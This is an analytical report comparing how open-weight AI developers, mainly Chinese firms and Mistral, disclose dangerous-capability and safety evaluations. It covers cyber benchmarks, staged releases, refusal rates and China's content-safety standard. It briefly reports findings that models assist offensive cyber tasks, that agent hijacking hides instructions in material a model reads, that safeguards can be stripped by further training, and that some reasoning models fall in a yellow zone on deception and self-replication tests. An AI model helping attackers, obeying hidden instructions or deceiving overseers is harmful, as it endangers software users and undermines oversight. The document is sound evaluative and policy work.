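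The report also gives GLM-5's score on CyberGym, the test built on real software vulnerabilities that Mistral later used to promote Large 4. GLM-5 scored 43.2, up from 23.5 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Among the models compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher, with 50.6. Z.ai lists CyberGym as a coding benchmark and doesn't discuss whether the improvement could help attackers, so the score doesn't count towards level 2. It does show that Z.ai was already measuring a dangerous capability six months before it delayed a model because of such a capability.

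Z.ai first released GLM-5 anonymously, under the name Pony Alpha, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A quarter of the users guessed that it was an unreleased Claude model. Z.ai was pleased to get feedback free of prejudice about Chinese models, but users could not look up how the developer had tested the model.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and outside organisations soon published much of what Z.ai might have reported itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished an assessment on 8 July and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

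CAISI works for a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, so it is useful that a second source outside that government agrees. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when tested. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in other testing. That puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind Anthropic's models.

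SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology and found that it trailed two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by a few months. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's account. "Dual-use" means the same knowledge serves both legitimate work and attacks.

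SaferAI's result is worrying because GLM-5.2 combines high capability with a lack of refusals. The capability scores are also easier to interpret because refusals did not lower them, though an attacker could still raise the model's capability with further training.

CAISI's findings on safeguards are a little milder than SaferAI's. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models, and that its safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits. The findings may differ because of the test material, since a model can decline some direct questions about pathogens and still carry out a technical task in the same field.

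CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. This would help a company keep outsiders from taking over a product built on GLM-5.2. It does little against deliberate misuse, because the model already agrees to help without a jailbreak.

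Reflection AI later added biology results, in which GLM-5.2 had the highest virology score of the thirteen open-weight models tested. Z.ai could have reported at level 2 by running similar tests itself and explaining the risk. The comparison doesn't include codes for Z.ai's own documents on GLM-5.2.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai treated the next model's cyber skill as both a selling point and a danger. It specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, roughly double GLM-5's result from February. It outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though closed models can lose points on such tests by declining tasks, as the comparisons with Mistral's Large 4 showed. GLM-5.3 scored lower than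 both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a real vulnerability into a working attack.

Z.ai announced the model in mid-August but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners worked with it in controlled settings. It publicly cited the risk of misuse as one reason for the delay. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay this way before. Wagner has a connection to Z.ai, since Concordia AI co-wrote its risk framework three months later, but he limited his claim to what he knew.

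Mistral took a very similar precaution with Large 4 in October, about two months after the Chinese company. It let security firms and state authorities use the model before it published the weights.

It is harder to tell how much the delay achieved. Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Finding real flaws in widely used software is stronger evidence of skill than benchmark scores, and it helps defenders if maintainers fix the flaws in time. Two weeks is very little time for that, especially since users must then install the fixes. Once the weights are public, attackers can search the same projects for flaws that aren't in the ledger.

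eWeek reports that Z.ai keeps sensitive exploit features restricted to vetted partners. On Z.ai's own service, that restriction can last. In the downloaded model it can last only if Z.ai left the skills out of the published weights, because a restriction that depends on a customer's account doesn't travel with the file.

GLM-5.3 could be at level 1 or level 2, depending on how Z.ai presents the cyber scores in its release documents. Z.ai has a better claim to level 2 than Mistral does for Large 4, because it gave the danger as a reason for withholding the weights. If Z.ai connects the CyberGym result to that decision in the documents, the model reaches level 2 for cyber. If it lists the score only among the model's strengths, the case is nearly the same as Mistral's. Level 3 would require a score at which Z.ai would have withheld the weights, and no such score is known.

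### Z.ai's framework for open weights

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The closest it has come is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it published jointly with Concordia AI 21 months after that deadline. Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.ai.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

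- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously retrained.
- In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- In the red zone, it should suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can't recall it, and other organisations have to deal with the consequences.

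Much of the advice suits open weights better than closed-model companies' frameworks do. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the capabilities that a well-resourced attacker could draw out by training the model further. They consider tampering tests necessary and cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as an example. They also argue that dangerous-capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, partly because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for unskilled people to download.

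The framework also deals with the main weakness of marginal-risk tests, which is that many small increases can add up. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers compare a new model with what is already available and periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines relied on comparisons with existing models without such a review.

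The thresholds are vague. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the damage. They place a model over the threshold when the first three factors together exceed society's resilience, but they give no scale for any of the four and call for a "holistic judgment". METR's template, by contrast, specifies a success rate on hacking tasks of a stated difficulty, which an outsider could check.

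The fourth factor has another problem. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on the receiving society's resilience, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer would presumably have to either go by the least resilient society, which could rule out almost any strong model, or accept that some countries will bear more risk than they can absorb.

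A companion document that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory sets out more specific red lines for cyber offence, biology and other areas. Z.ai's framework adopts these red lines and advises a wider safety margin for open weights, but doesn't specify how wide.

The framework's own list of risks leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than releasing a closed model does. That is a reason to think the risk is similar for open and closed models, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The similarity is also debatable, because a company that runs its own model can watch for an unauthorised copy and shut it down, whereas Reflection AI cannot do that for someone else's copy of Beam. A developer that also used the companion document would at least find red lines for loss of control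 there.

More importantly, the framework recommends what developers should do, but Z.ai doesn't promise to apply it to the next GLM model or make any other commitment. Without one, the document doesn't count as a frontier safety framework in this comparison, so there is still no Chinese company with a published framework, though Z.ai comes close. Z.ai arguably follows some of the advice already, since Tse and colleagues use the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. They add that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't give the results.

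Z.ai's earlier documentation does poorly by this standard. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights, and they ask for model documentation even in the green zone. They count DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper among the best examples. The GLM-5 report, published nine months earlier, has plenty of evaluation data, but none in the main text concerns safety.

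### Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3

*Kimi K2* (2025) presents a trillion-parameter model and includes a section on red-teaming. The provisional level 1 is based on the assumption that this section reports how often the model resisted harmful requests, as red-teaming results usually do. Such results would measure the model's willingness to comply. Reflection AI, a competitor, later found that the newer K3 had the highest score on two biology tests, which is a different kind of evidence.

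K3 is much larger. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and promises the weights by 27 July, along with a technical report on its architecture, training and evaluations. Moonshot published both, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The comparison doesn't code K3, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot continued the red-teaming it had reported for K2.

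On 23 July, four days before the deadline, AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for an earlier open-weight model.

Forkast writes of a "collapse of internal safety mechanisms", but the same assessment found, more reassuringly, that K3 never managed to execute arbitrary code (run a program of the attacker's choice on the target machine) in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 complied with the requests but presumably earned its 32% through partial progress towards an attack.

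The article uses this result to answer OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The answer is only partly convincing. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and an attacker can make many attempts. K3 is also a different model from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically for this kind of work. The result has no bearing on biology, where K3 was among the strongest open models.

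Moonshot had set its release date before the two institutes published their assessment, and it kept to that date. K3 was already available through the company's interface, so the institutes could have tested it without special help. Moonshot is not known to have responded publicly to their findings.

Z.ai announced its delay less than three weeks later. Both companies are Chinese start-ups that offered their models as a service before publishing the weights, and they waited for similar periods, about a week and a half for Moonshot and about two weeks for Z.ai. But Moonshot said it needed to work out technical details with the companies that would host the model, while Z.ai cited the danger of misuse. Z.ai may have had more reason to worry, given how it had trained GLM-5.3. It may also have needed some of its two weeks for technical work, because Tse and colleagues mention "release preparations"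 alongside the safety evaluations. Even so, the two companies gave the public quite different reasons for delaying, and the difference can't be explained by nationality because both are Chinese.

### Alibaba's separate classifier

Alibaba's main contribution here is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Ten months later, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which is much the same product.

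Qwen3Guard has the same limits as Shieldstral. Tse and colleagues, Z.ai's co-authors, write that anyone with a model's weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-ons. They still recommend them, because a classifier prevents accidents, deters unskilled attackers and gives other developers something to build on. As with Shieldstral, accuracy figures for Qwen3Guard wouldn't change the disclosure level of the model behind it.

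The comparison doesn't code the main Qwen reports, including *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), or anything Alibaba may have disclosed about misaligned behaviour in its models. This is a serious gap because Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot and so would be the best Chinese test of whether a larger company reports more. OpenAI included Qwen3 Thinking in its biology tests for gpt-oss, which provides some outside evidence about Qwen's capabilities.

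### Frontier-risk reports from research institutes

The most thorough Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a first assessment of many developers' models in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Four of these bear on loss of control, which Z.ai's framework does not list and Mistral covered for Large 4 in a single remark.

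No model crossed a red line in any area, and none reached the yellow zone for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. That exception matters more now than in 2025, because the leading Chinese companies have since made reasoning standard in their models. The cyber result is probably out of date, because CyberGym scores rose from 23.5 for GLM-4.7 to 84.5 for GLM-5.3.

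The lab updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. Version 1.5 has harder cyber scenarios, examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce the risks. But it covers five areas instead of seven and no longer includes biological and chemical risks. The omission is unfortunate because the first version could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for those risks.

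Chinese institutions besides Shanghai AI Laboratory also develop frameworks for evaluating frontier risks. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, present one in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

An institute can compare many developers' models on equal terms, but it usually tests a model that people can already download. Only the developer is sure to have the weights before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to release them. For this reason, the institutes' reports don't raise any model's disclosure level.

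Concordia AI developed the zones and red lines with Shanghai AI Laboratory, then adapted them for open-weight models with Z.ai. But Z.ai is not known to have published a test that places one of its own models in a zone.

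## Chinese and non-Chinese developers scored side by side

Mistral scores no better than the Chinese developers when the same graders assess both. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment, and Mistral had the lowest overall score of the nine companies. Mistral also ranked below DeepSeek and Alibaba on a broader index of corporate transparency. The Chinese developers look worse than the non-Chinese ones in a table of safeguards reported for ten popular open-weight models, but the table omits Mistral, and nearly all its non-Chinese models come from large American companies.

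### What the AI Safety Index graded

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven reviewers. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade per domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, and the table shows the five lowest-scoring companies.

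| Company | Model in the risk assessment | Weights | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Closed | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Open | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

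Risk assessment is the domain closest to catastrophic-risk reporting. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for drawing out a model's full ability, human uplift trials, outside review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding safety flaws. The Institute looked for results on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. It found none for Large 3, V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max. For GLM-5 it found only the CyberGym score, which it set aside because Z.ai had not presented it as risk assessment.

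The four companies share an F but may not be exactly equal, because an F covers a range of averages. xAI's overall score of 0.65, for example, is also an F. If each of Mistral's five Fs were worth zero, its overall score would be about 0.12 instead of 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it a grade above F somewhere. But the evidence listed for risk assessment is almost identical for all four, so any difference there is probably small.

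The Index is limited for this comparison because it grades flagship models. The C+ that OpenAI and Google each received for risk assessment therefore reflects the closed models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not gpt-oss or Gemma. The evidence also predates GLM-5.3, Large 4 and the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. In AFP's French story, carried by the financial site Boursorama, Mistral said that the grading was designed for closed models and "penalises open-weight models", because the companies that adopt an open model decide how to calibrate and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their situation requires.

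Developers that publish their weights can hardly do well on one of the nine indicators for current harms, which covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. The Institute notes that Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai all released their flagship weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. But openness also helps a little, because developers get credit on the user privacy indicator in the same domain for weights that customers can host themselves.

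If the method penalised open weights heavily, other open developers should have scored as badly as Mistral. Z.ai and DeepSeek both publish the weights of their flagships, and both scored higher. Z.ai scored 0.88, more than twice Mistral's score, while DeepSeek had a much smaller lead with 0.47. Alibaba releases many open models, but it is not a fair comparison because the flagship that the Institute assessed is closed.

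The objection is weakest on risk assessment, where it would help Mistral most. A developer can run a dangerous-capability evaluation before it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and Reflection AI did for Beam. Mistral's customers can add controls to a product, but a bank that installs Large 3 lacks the means to find out whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

Mistral also didn't answer the Institute's survey, which asked each company about practices that its documents might not mention. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer. Z.ai did answer, which may have helped its score, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't, and they still finished above Mistral.

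### Why the Chinese companies finished ahead

The Institute writes of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary documents common in the United States.

A Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. The Institute credits all three Chinese companies with doing so but found no watermarking at Mistral. The requirement may well have raised the Chinese companies' grades for current harms without making them any more forthcoming about catastrophic risk.

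Regulation can't explain the whole lead, because DeepSeek works under the same national rules as Z.ai and scored about half as much. It doesn't explain the tie on risk assessment either. The Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so the reviewers had little legal compliance to reward there.

The Chinese companies also did better on most of the safety benchmarks that the Institute collected. The table shows the results most relevant to refusals. HELM Safety combines five tests, and AIR-Bench uses 5,694 requests that a model should decline under various laws and company policies.

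| Measure (higher is safer) | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | Alibaba Qwen3.6 Max preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, share refused | 40% | 78% | 94% | 86% |
| HELM Safety average | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| HELM Safety, recalculated without the bias test | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Hazardous virology questions, share refused | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The HELM result is less damaging to Mistral than it looks. Large 3 scored 0.14 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with three options, where guessing would give about 0.33. HELM counts an answer only if it matches the expected text exactly, so the model probably often answered in the wrong format. Google's Gemini scored zero on BBQ, and its published average equals the average of its other four tests. Excluding BBQ for Mistral as well raises its average to 0.81, slightly above Z.ai's. No such correction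 is available for AIR-Bench, where Mistral is far behind.

The virology row, which uses questions that experts had marked as too hazardous to answer, matters most for catastrophic risk. The Chinese models are much better at declining ordinary harmful requests, but they answered nearly all the virology questions, as Mistral's model did. GLM-5.1 refused 94% of the AIR-Bench requests but only 1.6% of the virology questions. Such low refusal rates aren't limited to open-weight models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 0.5%.

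### Safeguards reported for ten popular models

Casper and colleagues compared what developers report about safeguards suited to open weights. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, among those that had released a foundation model in 2025. They read the documents for each organisation's most downloaded model.

They looked for five safeguards: removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies after release. For each safeguard, they recorded whether the documents gave it no mention, a few sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

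None of the ten models' documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. The table shows the other two safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Country | Safety-related data curation | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
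| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | China | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | United States | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | United States | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

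Developers mention data curation for one of the four Chinese models and five of the six others. This is the best evidence in this comparison that Chinese developers say less, but it's weak. Assigning the six mentions at random among the ten models would give the four Chinese ones one or none about 12% of the time. LLaDA-8B, one of the Chinese models without a mention, also comes from a university group, and excluding it makes the Chinese count one of three.

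All five non-Chinese models with a mention come from large American technology companies, and the only Chinese model with one comes from Alibaba, which is also very large. The South Korean model has nothing in any column, like DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. The table therefore compares Chinese developers mainly with large American companies and includes no small Western lab whose results could separate the effect of country from that of size.

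Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, and found no such gap there. Developers mention safety-related data curation for one of the two Chinese models (Alibaba's Wan, but not Tencent's HunyuanVideo) and one of the four others. The non-Chinese developers in this group (Stability AI, Black Forest Labs and Lightricks) are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, which again suggests that the largest American companies are the exception.

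Tampering tests bear more directly on catastrophic risk than data curation does, since a developer could be counted as mentioning data curation just by writing that it removed pornography. Developers reported tampering tests for none of the four Chinese models and for one of the six others, gpt-oss. Google, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft and LG reported none, like the Chinese developers.

Mistral doesn't appear in the table because it wasn't among the ten organisations. Casper and colleagues say they didn't intend the table as a scorecard. They recorded how much developers wrote without judging its quality, and they warn that a developer may have used a safeguard it doesn't mention.

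### Mistral on general transparency

Mistral also scores poorly on general openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average was about 41. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Mistral, xAI and Midjourney made up the bottom group, which averaged 15. Since xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, Mistral must have scored between about 16 and 18.

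Mistral had lost 37 points since the previous year, more than two thirds of its score. Scores fell generally, which may be partly due to a new set of indicators, but Mistral lost more points than any other company scored in both years.

The comparison between Mistral and the Chinese companies is fairly even-handed. Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own transparency reports, but Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all didn't, so the researchers gathered the information on each by hand. However, the researchers don't list Mistral among the developers of open flagship models, so they presumably assessed one of its closed models, and open developers tend to score higher.

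Few of the index's 100 indicators concern catastrophic risk. Five come under the heading of risks, which also covers problems such as bias and unreliability, and one more covers risk thresholds. Most of the rest concern training data, computing power, energy, customers and usage policies, so a company could gain dozens of points without mentioning biological weapons.

It does support the idea that Mistral leaves out catastrophic risk partly because it leaves out most things, which is less true of DeepSeek. The two companies could therefore have the same disclosure level for different reasons, so a tie between them is weaker evidence of a common cause than it would be if they were otherwise alike.

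### Country and framework together

None of these outside comparisons uses the disclosure levels, so the next table collects the level each model received. Reflection AI is in the left-hand column because of its Open Safety Framework.

| | Published framework | No published framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Not Chinese** | OpenAI, gpt-oss: 3<br>Reflection AI, Beam: 3<br>Google, Gemma 4: 1, barely<br>Meta, Muse Spark Open: unsettled | Thinking Machines, Inkling: 2<br>Mistral, Large 4: 1<br>Mistral, Large 3, Small 4 and Medium 3.5: 0, provisional |
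| **Chinese** | None | Z.ai, GLM-5.3: 1 or 2<br>Z.ai, GLM-4.5: 1<br>Z.ai, GLM-5: 0, provisional<br>Moonshot, Kimi K2: 1, provisional<br>DeepSeek, R1: 0 at release (provisional), 1 in *Nature*<br>DeepSeek, V4: 0, provisional |

Sparse reporting isn't distinctively Chinese. If it were, non-Chinese developers without a framework would be at level 2 or 3. Thinking Machines is, but Mistral isn't, and Mistral's four models score much like the Chinese ones. Sparse reporting isn't typical of all open-weight developers either, since OpenAI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines all published dangerous-capability results.

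The pattern that fits best is that developers with a framework report more, whatever their country. But Google and Thinking Machines are exceptions among the settled cases, and two exceptions are a lot with so few developers.

Every developer in the table known to have reached level 2 or 3 is American, a pattern that the division into Chinese and non-Chinese hides. Perhaps some American developers report unusually much, and the Chinese companies are like everyone else. Being American isn't enough to put a developer in that group, as Google shows.

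Testing this idea would take more developers from other countries. Mistral is the only developer in the table that is neither American nor Chinese, so much of the case against a specifically Chinese explanation depends on one French company. Cohere in Canada and LG in South Korea would be the most useful additions. LG may resemble Mistral, since its row is empty in the table by Casper and colleagues, but that table covers only technical safeguards, so LG could still have published a capability test.

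### Mistral and Z.ai

Z.ai is the closest Chinese match for Mistral. Both companies publish the weights of their flagship models, and both missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. The documents for Mistral's Large 3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 are provisionally scored at level 0. Each company later advertised a model's cyber skills and let security partners use it before publishing the weights.

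Z.ai has been slightly more forthcoming than Mistral, the opposite of what we would expect if something specific to China were suppressing this kind of reporting. Z.ai gave the danger of misuse as a reason for delaying GLM-5.3, and it helped write a risk framework for open weights, though it hasn't committed to following it. It also answered the Institute's survey, where it admitted that it had commissioned no outside safety testing of GLM-5 before release. Mistral disclosed less than that about Large 3.

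The Institute also notes that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, but it gives no details of those evaluations. Z.ai therefore seems to have tested GLM-5 for safety and left the results out of the main text of its technical report. The tests may have covered only content security, but the report's level 0 score probably doesn't mean that Z.ai did no safety testing.

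Mistral is ahead of Z.ai on a few points. It gave outside partners slightly more time with Large 4 than Z.ai gave them with GLM-5.3, and it volunteered a remark about loss of control. Overall the two companies are close, and a reader of their safety documentation with the names removed would have trouble telling which was Chinese.

However, Z.ai may not be typical of Chinese developers. It was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit itself, which suggests that it was already more engaged with frontier risk than its domestic rivals. Comparing Mistral and DeepSeek on their latest coded models slightly favours Mistral, since its Large 4 is at level 1 and DeepSeek's V4 is provisionally at level 0. On each company's best result, they tie at level 1, though DeepSeek reported far more detail.

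### Large 4 and Chinese models of similar capability

A fair comparison should also match the models' capabilities. Large 4 is easiest to match on cyber skill, because its preview version tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. Z.ai's disclosure was scored only for the main GLM-5.3 model, which is at level 1 or 2, while Large 4 is at level 1. The Chinese developer therefore disclosed at least as much as the French one at similar cyber ability.

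Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored somewhat higher, would be another good match, but it has no disclosure level yet. A detailed risk section in its documents would widen the gap between Mistral and its Chinese rivals, while a lack of any safety content would make Mistral look better.

Matching on general ability is harder, because Large 4 trails at least five Chinese open-weight models. A tie in disclosure levels is therefore somewhat generous to the Chinese side, since a Chinese company that releases a clearly stronger model and reports no more than Mistral did is probably leaving out more that matters. The comparison doesn't show how often this happens, because several of the strongest recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1, haven't been coded.

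Large 4's lower general ranking doesn't show that Mistral had less to report about biology, because Beam's results showed that general ability predicts dangerous knowledge poorly.

### How much silence reveals

A Chinese company is silent on catastrophic risk if its documents are at level 0 or 1. The baseline matters because that silence is weaker evidence of a cause specific to China the more often companies without such a cause are silent too.

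Suppose a China-specific cause affects 100 of 200 hypothetical companies. Before we look at any documents, a given company has a 50% chance of being affected. Suppose also that the cause makes silence 95% likely, so 95 of the affected companies are silent.

If only 10% of the unaffected companies are silent, there are 105 silent companies, and 95 of them are affected. Silence then raises the probability of a China-specific cause from 50% to about 90%. If 80% of the unaffected companies are silent, there are 175 silent companies, including the same 95 affected ones. Silence is then almost no evidence of a China-specific cause, because it raises the probability only to about 54%.

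The table adds the lowest and highest estimates found earlier for the share of smaller open developers outside China that were silent, 17% and 67%. Both come from only six companies, three of them uncoded. The even starting odds and the 95% are still invented.

| Silence among unaffected companies | Probability of a China-specific cause if the company is silent | Probability if it reports at level 2 or 3 |
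|---|---|---|
| 10% (invented) | 90% | 5% |
| 17% (low end of the range) | 85% | 6% |
| 67% (high end of the range) | 59% | 13% |
| 80% (invented) | 54% | 20% |

The range supports quite different conclusions. At 17%, a Chinese company's silence on catastrophic risk gives good reason to suspect a cause specific to China, but at 67% it gives hardly any. Coding the documents of Cohere, Ai2 and LG would narrow the range considerably and would probably be more informative than coding those of three more Chinese companies.

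Silence from several Chinese companies is only somewhat stronger evidence than silence from one. If 80% of unaffected companies are silent, three silent companies raise the probability to about 63%. That calculation treats the companies as independent, but rivals read one another's reports and copy what is customary. If DeepSeek leaves out a risk section and Moonshot follows its example, the second omission adds very little evidence.

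When silence is common, a company that reports provides stronger evidence than one that doesn't. In the last row of the table, a silent company moves the probability by four percentage points and a reporting company moves it by thirty. This is why GLM-5.3's level, which is still unsettled, matters. If Z.ai's release documents present the cyber scores as a danger, a Chinese company has published the kind of result that a China-specific cause is supposed to suppress. That wouldn't rule out such a cause at other companies, or for subjects more sensitive than software flaws, but it would be stronger evidence than another DeepSeek report that doesn't discuss catastrophic risk.

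## What the comparison implies for the regulatory explanation

Of the causes that could be specific to China, regulation is the easiest to examine because the rules are public. The best argument for it is that Chinese developers document what their regulator checks, which is content security. A safety team that spends its time on questions about subversion, discrimination and obscenity ends up with refusal scores to publish. On this account, nobody measures how much the model would help someone grow a pathogen because no official asks.

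The regulatory explanation is partly right. China's safety standard concentrates on content, and DeepSeek's safety report for R1 looks a lot like it. But Mistral leaves out catastrophic risk, which Chinese rules don't explain, and two recent Chinese reports seem to leave out even the content tests.

### What China's regulator checks

Companies that file a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities must assess its safety and submit a report. The 2024 version of China's standard for these services, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, set out that procedure. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the standard specified what the security assessment in Article 17 of China's interim rules for generative AI involved.

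The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
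| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical and financial content |

The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. It needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and grade the model's answers by hand, then run a sample of at least the same size through keyword filters or classifiers. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks.

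Two further question sets test refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and at most 5% in the other. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

None of the 31 risks concerns helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. One of them is "other content prohibited by laws", so an assessor could still fail an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent. But that would measure the model's willingness to help, not its ability.

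Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a November 2025 report in which the government research institute CAICT similarly notes that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

### How far DeepSeek's report follows the standard

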